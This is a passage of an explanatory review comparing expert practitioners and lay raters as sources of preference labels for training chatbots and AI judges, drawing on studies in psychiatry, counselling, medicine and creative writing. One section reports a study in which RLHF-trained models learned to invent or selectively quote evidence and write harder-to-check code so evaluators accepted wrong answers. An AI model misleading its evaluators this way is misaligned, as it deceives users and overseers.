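Hirota and colleagues also report that experts agreed more about which ideas were above average than about exact scores. Pairwise choices might produce more agreement too, since they also ignore exact scores. But the two measures of agreement aren't directly comparable, because chance agreement gives an alpha of 0, whereas two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33. The overlaps between experts include 0.33 and 0.43, which are at or near that level, but also 0.71, so the evidence that simpler choices increase agreement is mixed.

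Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score some of these business proposals again after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages would fit a sample of only eight scores, so the true rate of change could be quite different. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found similar inconsistency among ordinary raters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and reached the same diagnosis 53% of the time.

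Lin and colleagues also asked nine experts to write down their criteria. They then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert, using the expert's professional background either alone or with the criteria. Adding the criteria made the model's predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

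The researchers suggest that much expert judgement relies on tacit knowledge, which experts can't fully put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations. The psychiatrists' accounts of their own priorities may be rationalisations too.

The model's weakness is another possible explanation. It predicted scores correctly only 4% of the time for innovativeness and 6% for user need, while random guessing on the scales that Hirota and colleagues describe would be right 20% to 25% of the time. A model that does worse than guessing isn't a good test of whether written criteria capture what an expert knows. But if experts can't state their criteria, companies that replace preference labels with rubrics will lose some of the expert judgement they are paying for.

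### Disagreement before chatbots

Psychiatrists disagreed about patients before anyone asked them to evaluate chatbots. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. To test the new definitions, 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada had two clinicians interview each patient on separate occasions. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how well their diagnoses agreed.

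| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression (proposed) | −0.004 |

Of the 23 adult and child diagnoses that the trials could measure well, agreement was good or very good for 14, questionable for six and unacceptable for three. Agreement also varied by place, with a kappa for major depression of 0.42 in Los Angeles and 0.13 in San Antonio.

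Some of this disagreement may have arisen because patients told the two clinicians different things. Many of the reliability tests for the previous edition avoided this by having both clinicians watch the same recorded interview. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that clinicians in the field trials had to reach a diagnosis after one interview, with little information from other sources. But clinicians also disagree when they all read the same written cases. An international survey that used such cases, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, found an alpha of 0.48, which it describes as two clinicians agreeing about half the time.

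Someone who rates a chatbot's reply to a depressed user has to judge both the user's condition and what a chatbot should do about it. Clinicians still often disagree when diagnosing depression, despite having had decades to agree on how to define it, and they have had only a few years to think about chatbots. Poor agreement on chatbot answers is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that these psychiatrists were careless. Psychiatrists can agree well on some questions, as the high figures for dementia and post-traumatic stress show.

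### Error, standards and missing context

Pharmacists can disagree for different reasons, and the company would need to respond differently to each, but the labels look the same. If two pharmacists disagree about answer B, the short reply that warned a man on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, one may have read too quickly and missed the warfarin. Or both may have understood the question, but one thinks a good reply must also suggest a safer painkiller. Or one may be picturing a healthy man of 40, while the other pictures a man of 80 who has had a stomach ulcer.

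If practitioners disagree because of error, training, clearer criteria and second opinions should help. A company can estimate how much error there is by giving practitioners some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, which Jafari and colleagues did not do. Removing differences in strictness may not be enough. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports two studies in which psychiatrists estimated how much work patients could still do in their last job. Consistent differences between psychiatrists fell from 24% of the variation in the first study to 7% in the second, but the ICC rose only from 0.38 to 0.47. In the second study, two psychiatrists' estimates still differed by more than 25 percentage points in 38% of comparisons.

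Training practitioners is the wrong remedy if they have different standards, because it would teach some of them to apply a standard they reject. A company could instead fit a separate model to each school of thought, such as one to labels from psychiatrists who want explicit disclaimers and another to labels from those who think a referral is enough. This makes sense only if several practitioners share each standard and apply it consistently, since a model fitted to one psychiatrist might reproduce that person's quirks. Hirota and colleagues' results suggest that individual practitioners can be consistent, but neither their study nor Jafari and colleagues' shows that practitioners fall into recognisable schools.

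If raters disagree because they lack context, better prompts are the remedy. HealthBench is the largest test of that explanation. Its physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. For part of the data, other physicians had recorded whether each prompt was unclear or lacked information, or whether the question had no settled answer in medicine.

| Type of prompt | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
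|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when the medical evidence was unsettled, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the prompt was incomplete or unclear. The criteria may partly explain the difference, since physicians also disagreed more about whether a chatbot had asked for enough context than about most other things.

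The two pharmacists might agree if the warfarin question included the man's age and medical history. But real users often leave out such details. If a company collected labels only on complete prompts, its model would have little chance to learn when to ask a clarifying question before answering.

Missing context also explains only about 3% of the variation in whether HealthBench's physicians disagreed. Differences in their general leniency seem to matter little, accounting for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, perhaps because they judged narrow criteria as met or not met instead of giving scores from 1 to 5. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of physician, answer and criterion. A physician who tolerates blunt advice about a rash but not about chest pain would contribute to it, and so would one who was tired while grading. No physician graded the same case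 twice, so the data can't separate differing standards from chance.

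## Does it change the model whose labels it learns from?

In theory, practitioners' labels and lay raters' labels can produce models that behave in opposite ways. In the warfarin example, answer A, which omits the bleeding risk, scores 0.62 points higher than B under the lay labels and 1.39 points lower under the practitioners' labels. Under the exact solution to RLHF, with β at 0.1 as before, a model trained only on the lay labels would be about 490 times as likely to write A as B, while one trained only on the practitioners' labels would be about a million times as likely to write B as A.

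A real reward model, however, learns from thousands of pairs, and the two groups choose the same answer in many of them. Only an experiment can show whether the remaining disagreements noticeably change the model.

### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers would collect pairs of answers and ask both practitioners and lay raters to label every pair. They would then train two copies of the same base model in the same way, one on each set of labels, and give both models new prompts. Practitioners and lay people who had supplied none of the labels would compare the new answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would also check the answers against facts, such as the interactions listed in a drug reference. Without that check, each group might prefer the model whose answers suited its tastes, and the comparison wouldn't show which model gave better advice.

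Both models would need the same number of labels, and each would need several training runs because two runs on identical labels can also differ. With 500 new prompts, each judged once, the standard error on the share of judgments favoring one model would be about two percentage points. The test could detect a 55 to 45 split but would probably miss 52 to 48. A company would also want to compare the two sources on equal budgets, such as 1,000 practitioner labels against 10,000 cheaper lay ones.

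No published experiment appears to have done all this. OpenAI reported a fall in undesired answers after working with clinicians, but there was no comparison with a model trained on lay labels.

The MultiPref dataset could support part of the test. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as covering 5,323 prompts, with four labels per pair from workers of different expertise. Researchers could fit one reward model to the more expert workers' labels and another to the rest, but they would still have to train a chatbot with each. *ResponseRank* also calls all 227 raters crowdworkers, so dividing them by expertise might not separate practitioners from lay people.

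*ResponseRank* used the four labels to train the reward model on how much raters agreed about each pair, information that ordinary pooling discards. This raised the model's score on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over standard training.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of training data can matter more than a reward model's size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 68.8 on the JudgeBench test, while an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 61.5. But the smaller model also started from a newer base model, and people and AI curated its data together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who supplied the labels.

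### Therapists' principles and GPT-4o's labels

One of the closest examples of a model trained to practitioners' standards is in counselling. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs. Practitioners wrote the standards, but GPT-4o used them to label the pairs.

The paper's co-authors in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply to a client. Four cover empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three are that the reply encourages clients to explore their feelings, supports their autonomy, and suits how ready they are to change. The team collected 26,483 client messages from existing datasets and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each one as a psychotherapist. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle.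 In each pair of replies, the one with the higher average became the preferred reply, and the team kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least one point.

Two psychotherapists hired through Upwork then labelled 200 of the pairs. One agreed with the dataset's label on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. They agreed with each other on 174, or 87%. That is much higher than the agreement Jafari and colleagues found among psychiatrists, but the one-point rule had already removed pairs of similar quality, which are the hardest to agree on. The therapists judged each pair on the seven principles as well as overall, which probably encouraged them to apply the same standards.

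Using GPT-4o saved a lot of money. The therapists earned about $60 an hour, so if each pair took a therapist three minutes, labelling the whole dataset once would cost about $110,000.

A reward model trained on PsyCoPref chose the same reply as the dataset's label in 97.8% of test pairs, compared with 87.3% for the best of three existing reward models. But GPT-4o also labeled the test pairs, so the score mainly shows that the reward model learned to imitate GPT-4o. It agreed with GPT-4o's labels more often than the therapists did, although the test used only the best and worst replies to each message.

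The team also trained the same base model on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, with and without PsyCoPref. Adding PsyCoPref raised accuracy on the counselling test from 81.7% to 97.5%, and on RewardBench from 86.6% to 87.2%. The new labels therefore changed what the reward model preferred in counselling without making it worse elsewhere. But PsyCoPref also added more data, all of it about counselling, so lay people's labels on the same replies might also have helped, which the team did not test.

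The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4o compare their replies with its own. They first trained on the existing pairs with DPO. In an iterative version, the chatbot wrote eight new replies to each message, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the chatbot was trained on that pair.

| Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's replies |
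|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| After DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| After iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Length explains part of the improvement. After ordinary DPO, the model won almost three-quarters of comparisons with no limit on length, but only about half when its replies were as long as GPT-4o's. The iterative version still won easily at similar length.

GPT-4o was an awkward choice of judge. AI judges often favour their own answers, which would have lowered the new model's win rate, but the model had also learned from GPT-4o's scores, which would have raised it. The therapists' judgments of 200 pairs of replies from the best model and GPT-4o are better evidence. The therapists agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 82.5% of the time and clearly preferred the new model overall, though they found it less clear than GPT-4o when its replies had no length limit.

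The result also depends on what the principles leave out. In one example, a person describes fearing that relatives would kill them and strangers were trying to poison them. The paper presents the new model's reply as better because it is warmer and explores the person's experiences in more detail. Neither reply suggests a medical assessment, though a psychiatrist might consider that the most important point. The short definitions of the seven principles don't mention referral, so a model could score well on them without learning when to refer someone. The researchers say a therapist should review the model's replies before clients see them.

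PsyCoPref shows that criteria from practitioners, applied by an AI judge, can produce a chatbot that therapists prefer. It can't show whether clients prefer the chatbot, or whether labels from clients or crowdworkers would have produced a worse one.

### Learning from experts' work

Experts can also influence a model through what they write. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

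In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. An odds ratio above 1 means judges favoured the AI passage.

| Judgement | Writers' odds ratio | Writers choosing AI | Readers' odds ratio | Readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting only | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
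| Style, prompting only | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The paper describes the writers' original preference as six- to eight-fold, which makes it sound stronger than it was. Its odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If judges choose the AI passage 58% of the time, the odds are 58/42 and 42/58, so the ratio is about 1.9, although they choose it only 1.4 times as often as the human passage. The table's percentages for prompting come from reversing this calculation, and they imply that the writers chose the human passage for quality a little under three times as often as the AI one.

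Fine-tuning narrowed but did not close the gap between writers and readers. On quality, the gap fell from about 31 percentage points to 12, which was still statistically significant.

The study fine-tuned a model to predict the next word in an author's books. This training used no judgements about which of two passages is better, including those made by the 28 writers. The study therefore shows that training on experts' writing can change a model in ways that both groups notice, but it doesn't compare the two groups as sources of labels.

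An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector rated as more machine-like, and clichés explained part of this. The readers did not penalise clichés. Training the original models on the writers' choices might therefore have discouraged clichés, while training them on the readers' choices might have done little to reduce them.

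The readers' labels would also have been very noisy. Their agreement on the quality of prompted passages (kappa) was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this because people's tastes in literature vary. A company could still learn the readers' slight average preference from enough labels, but that average would poorly predict what any one reader liked.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons behind such choices. Their 28 expert judges and the writing task appear to be the same, so the results aren't independent confirmation, but they also used 131 lay judges. The lay judges tended to praise passages that were clear, well organised or moving, while the experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. In interviews, many experts said that learning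 they had preferred AI writing made them doubt their own judgement. A company that told experts the source of each passage might therefore get different labels.

Fine-tuning also made the AI passages more popular with readers, so meeting the writers' standards didn't put readers off. If the same were true of labels, a company could train on experts' choices without losing its users' approval. Literary style may be an unusually easy case, though. A reader loses little by choosing a clichéd passage, and someone who likes a long, comforting answer may still dislike a short one that tells them not to take a painkiller.

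### Rewards that can't detect a wrong answer

If the source of a reward can't check an answer, training may make the model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

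The team tried two reward models for the story questions. One learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots, and the other from people who had judged arguments without a time limit. A program earned a reward if it passed two simple tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

New evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after training. For the story questions, 35 people from Upwork had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. These evaluators measured the result of the training but did not supply the rewards.

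After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were barely more accurate. The share of wrong story answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Arena reward model, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward model. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The story model learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and the programs became harder to read.

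Later work casts doubt on how much ordinary preference training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. Training had no way to reward accuracy, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

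Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena experiment with the full story, a newer base model and other changes, including having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other story reward model, and they made only limited checks of the programming task. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

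The Arena reward model was trained on ordinary users' votes, yet the model trained with it became more accurate once both had access to the story. Lay preferences therefore don't always train a model to bluff. But the story contains the evidence needed to check an answer, whereas a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin doesn't mention the risk of bleeding. A reward model trained on lay labels would need to have already learned about that risk and to connect it with what raters prefer.

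Training can also lose practitioners' knowledge when the reward applies to a whole answer. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images. Because experts' labels are expensive, developers often treat an existing reference answer as the preferred one and train the model to favour it over another answer. The paper finds that DPO gives little reward to the medical phrases in these answers and mostly teaches the model the reference's style. The model gets better at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, but its clinical accuracy stops improving.

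A pharmacist's label could mislead a model in the same way. Choosing B over A rewards the bleeding warning, but also B's short sentences and lack of sympathy. If pharmacists labelled many pairs in which the correct answer was sometimes warm and sometimes curt, the model could learn which feature mattered. If the correct answers were nearly always curt, it might learn mainly to be curt. The medical imaging paper argues that more preference data won't solve its problem, and proposes training that gives credit to specific clinical content. Practitioners might therefore be more useful if they marked the sentence that made an answer right or wrong.

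### Whose judgement do AI judges share?

AI judges now supply some of the labels that people once supplied, as GPT-4o does in PsyCoPref. A company that uses an AI judge needs to know whether it judges more like a practitioner or a lay rater.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared experts, lay people and an AI judge, GPT-4. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judged pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field, and ten lay people per field judged the same pairs. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from GPT-3.5. The researchers also tried telling GPT-4 to act as an expert.

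| Agreement on which answer was better | Nutrition | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the AI judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the AI judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the AI judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with the AI judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The AI judge, GPT-4, agreed with lay people more than with experts. Telling it to act as an expert narrowed the gap from 16 percentage points to 8 in nutrition and from 20 to 12 in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the judge may have learned lay preferences during training. That is plausible, but the study didn't examine GPT-4's training data. Lay people and the judge could also have agreed because both favored detailed answers and missed the same mistakes.

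The explanations support this second possibility. The judge often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while experts wanted simple language and only as much detail as a client could use. Experts also noticed harmful advice that the judge missed. One psychologist called an answer "Like harmful, bad" because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

The researchers report a highly significant difference between experts and lay people, but 25 questions per field is a small sample. If each percentage is a share of those questions, the gap between 60% and 80% is five questions. A different set of questions might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

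### Newer AI judges

Newer AI judges can come close to physicians at deciding whether a short answer is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered each question. Ten physicians and nine AI judges then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained.

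All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each AI judge with the majority of all ten.

| Rater | Agreement with physicians' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 88.3% | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.616 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.327 |

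All nine judges were small or inexpensive models run at the lowest reasoning settings available, so stronger current models might match the physicians more closely. But MedQADE is an easier test of judgement than Szymanski and colleagues' comparisons. The physicians had a reference answer on screen and only had to decide whether each short reply was right, rather than choose between two acceptable replies to a worried patient.

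MedQADE also found that four of the five AI judges that had answered the questions themselves marked their own answers more generously than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A model trained on its own judgements could therefore keep some of its mistakes. Combining five judges by majority vote raised kappa by only 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone. Adding judges, like adding crowdworkers, helps little if they make the same errors.

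The judges also rarely abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. Their guesses on hard questions would therefore look the same in training data as their confident verdicts on easy ones.

AI judges seem to fall further behind when correctness is only part of the task. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) tested ways to measure whether AI-written comments that interpreted pupils' mathematical reasoning or gave feedback expressed the same ideas as experts' comments. Experts picked the comment that didn't belong in each set. An AI judge matched their choices 11% to 18% better than the other automatic methods did, but still fell short of the experts. Nam and colleagues recommend using it to decide which comments people should review, not to replace human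 reviewers.

Researchers judging ideas in their own field show a similar pattern. In *LigBench* (2026), an AI judge and PhD-level AI researchers compared 100 pairs of research ideas. They agreed on 71% of pairs for overall rating, 73% for soundness and 79% for contribution. Chance agreement would be about 50%, and the paper describes these results as strong agreement. The figures are similar to how often Szymanski and colleagues' experts agreed with one another. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons from active researchers and tested 14 models as judges. The models diverged from the researchers, especially on feasibility, which may be because people who have run experiments know what usually goes wrong even when the proposal doesn't mention it.

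Detailed criteria can help an AI judge. In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026), a judge based on GPT-5-mini checked whether explanations used the evidence that experts would use, such as a patient's age and temperature when predicting sepsis. Another AI model drafted the criteria from published research, and ten experts in medicine, psychology and cosmology corrected them. Each expert then reviewed 10 to 20 of the judge's verdicts, and the experts largely agreed with them. In medicine, the researchers first had to revise the judge's instructions several times, because some criteria depended on combinations of symptoms. The experts had helped to write the criteria and the instructions, so their agreement doesn't show whether other experts would agree with the judge.

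These newer studies show that AI judges can approach practitioners on some tasks. Because none of the studies included lay raters, they don't show whether AI judges still agree more with lay people on the tasks where the judges fall short.

Practitioners can also supply labels to train the judge. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated environment for testing AI in psychiatry, clinicians reviewed cases where the AI judge had low confidence. They saw the original conversation and five possible evaluations of it, and their preferences became DPO pairs for training the judge. A judge trained this way could evaluate many more answers than the clinicians could label, but it would repeat any mistakes it learned from them.

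Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used physicians' ratings of 110 difficult medical cases to calibrate an AI judge, which then assessed 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. Because the calibration depends on only 110 cases, a company would need to check that they included the kinds of error it most wanted to prevent. If none involved a drug interaction, for example, the judge could agree closely with the physicians on those cases and still fail to spot one elsewhere.

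As AI judges and reward models improve, ordinary crowdworkers' labels may become less useful. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often judge better than non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, the choice between practitioners and crowdworkers may matter more for a current model than it did for InstructGPT. The paper also says labels should reflect the preferences of the model's future users.

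## How can the two kinds of judgement be combined?

A company can buy labels from both groups, but if it simply pools the labels, the larger group can outvote the smaller, as in the warfarin example. Instead, it can weight raters by skill, divide the work between the groups, send only some pairs to practitioners, or keep the groups' judgements separate. The right choice depends mostly on why the raters disagree.

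### Weighting raters by estimated skill

If some raters make fewer mistakes than others, their labels should count for more, but a company usually has no answer key to identify them. Dawid and Skene published a way round this in 1979. It usually works as follows:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional right answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake.
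3. Work out the right answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make few mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest weighted vote between two options, a rater with estimated accuracy p gets a vote worth log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a vote worth 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

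The method assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose four lay raters and a pharmacist label 100 pairs of answers about medicines. All five choose correctly on 70 pairs. The other 30 involve a drug interaction that only the pharmacist knows about, and all four lay raters choose the wrong answer. The majority label matches the lay raters' label on every pair, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100% and the pharmacist's at 70%, when the true figures are 70% and 100%. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the pharmacist's vote now counts for even less. To prevent this, the company could estimate everyone's accuracy using pairs whose right answer it has already checked in a drug reference.

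Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate raters' skill while training the language model itself. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β)/K

K is the number of possible labels, and β is the rater's skill, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect reliability. Training adjusts β along with the model. If a rater's labels rarely fit what the model has learned from everyone else, β falls and those labels have little further effect. Unlike the Dawid-Skene method, this approach works even when each item has only one label.

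The researchers tested REALM on three sets of labels from real crowdworkers, covering personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. It was the most accurate method in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The lead averaged 4.2 points when each item had one label and 1.6 points when the researchers kept every label. But each pool included only the most and least reliable workers, so the differences in skill for REALM to detect were unusually large. On a fourth dataset, with trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

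REALM also beat ordinary training on the same labels in 152 of 162 comparisons that used simulated raters. The hardest simulations had one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. The table shows the trained model's accuracy when all three raters labelled every question.

| Test (number of options) | Random guessing | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
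| ARC, science (4) | 25% | 40.9% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| OpenBookQA, science (4) | 25% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| RiddleSense, riddles (5) | 20% | 33.2% | 19.8% | 39.4% |
| PubMedQA, biomedicine (3) | 33% | 28.5% | 18.6% | 60.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physics (2) | 50% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 64.8% |

Dawid-Skene did about as badly as guessing, or worse, because it treated the two bad raters as reliable. PIQA is the closest to preference labelling because its questions have two options. The bad raters were each right only 10% of the time, so with two options they usually agreed on the wrong answer, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random". REALM probably still worked because the starting model already tended towards the right answers. When the researchers used one good rater and nine bad ones, with one label per question, REALM's accuracy on PIQA fell to 43.6%, worse than tossing a coin.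 A pharmacist among nine lay raters who share a misconception would be in a similar position.

REALM's skill estimates are also least reliable when there are only two options. On PIQA, it estimated the good rater's β at 0.28 instead of 0.9. The basic version gives each rater a single β, although a pharmacist may be excellent on drug interactions and ordinary on travel advice. A second version estimates skill separately for each task. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters. REALM also works only with a fixed set of labels, so it can't yet be used to train a chatbot to write open-ended answers.

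A company that uses its raters to approve an AI judge can make the same mistake. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated pools of ten raters split into two groups, with splits ranging from nine and one to five and five. An AI judge that followed the larger group could pass the test even if it was somewhat noisier than the human raters. When the groups were unequal, a judge that gave both groups' views equal weight passed less often.

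Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate attention instead of skill. They show chatbot users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Someone who clicks at random will choose the stronger model's reply about half the time, so the method keeps only the labels from users who choose it more often. This assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model to the same degree. The method would drop the labels of an attentive pharmacist who liked the weaker model's shorter replies.

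### Practitioners write the criteria and others apply them

Practitioners can also decide what to look for and leave the checking to cheaper raters. Reese, Haimes and colleagues did this for chatbots' answers to people with psychosis in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026). They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. After trying the questions on three sample messages, they refined the questions that produced poor agreement.

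Two raters without clinical training then applied the questions to 64 answers from four models, making 448 judgements each. Their kappa was 0.80. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists often disagreed, though they had the harder task of scoring broad qualities from 1 to 5. In one of the 64 answers, Llama told a user who saw hostile green shadows to consider "creating a protective barrier". A rater who knows to look for it can see that this advice goes along with the delusion, even without psychiatric training.

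AI judges could apply some of the questions too. Of the three tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the raters' agreed verdicts, with a kappa of 0.75, and a majority vote of all three had 0.74. The majority vote almost always matched the raters on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help (0.97), but matched them much less on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion (0.34). People and AI judges can share this work most easily when the question is whether something is plainly present or absent.

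High agreement shows that the raters applied the questions consistently. No clinicians rated the 64 answers, so the agreement doesn't show whether the raters judged as clinicians would. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that clinically trained raters might have given more valid ratings.

Other clinicians might also reject some of the questions. An answer scores lower if it offers any advice beyond a referral or encourages the user to keep talking, so a reply with little more than a recommendation to seek professional help could pass all seven. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists would have called that reply a failure if it was cold enough to make the person close the chat. With this method, the people who write the questions settle such disagreements before the raters start, so a company should ask practitioners who didn't write the questions to review them.

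Szymanski and colleagues propose a fuller division of labour, based on the criteria they collected from dietitians, maths teachers and lay people. Practitioners start by writing criteria from the prompt alone, so that the model's answers don't influence their standards. A language model adds basic checks, such as whether an answer covers everything the prompt asked for, and helps people reword vague criteria. Lay users contribute criteria about clarity and layout while they test the product, which adds little cost if the company already planned those tests. If the company can afford it, practitioners then return to mark errors and omissions in the model's answers.

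The researchers have not tested this workflow, or checked whether criteria from these sources lead to more reliable scores. The optional last step may also be too important to skip, because the dietitians in the researchers' study thought of more safety criteria after reading the models' answers.

### Sending hard cases to practitioners

Many pairs are easy enough for a cheap rater, so a company can save money by using practitioners only for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with a language model's labels and use people to correct them:

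1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers fit a reward model to its labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If it puts the chosen answer far ahead, the researchers keep the label.
3. If it strongly prefers the rejected answer, they assume that GPT-4o made a mistake and reverse the label.
4. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. The researchers fit a new reward model to the labels they trust, with each human label counted four times, and repeat the process.

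On Anthropic's crowdworker dataset, GPT-4o alone chose the right answer in 74.7% of test pairs. After people had labelled 6% of the training pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less. Chatbots trained on the corrected labels also did slightly better than those trained on human labels alone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

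Anthropic's dataset has about 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is roughly 9,700. If practitioners charged $20 a label, labelling those pairs would cost about $190,000, compared with $3.2 million for the full set.

That saving is uncertain, because no practitioners took part and a model had changed some of the "human" labels. The researchers thought both public datasets contained many mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. They treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment. Since a reward model had already made the labels more consistent, another reward model could probably learn them from fewer examples.

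RLTHF also relies on mistakes looking unusual. If GPT-4o nearly always chose warm answers that left out a drug interaction, the reward model would learn to score them higher too, and nobody would send those pairs to a pharmacist. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the confident labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. Step 3 can even remove a correct label. If GPT-4o chose the curt answer B because of the warfarin interaction, a reward model that had learned to score warm answers higher might reverse the choice.

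### How to spend $10,000

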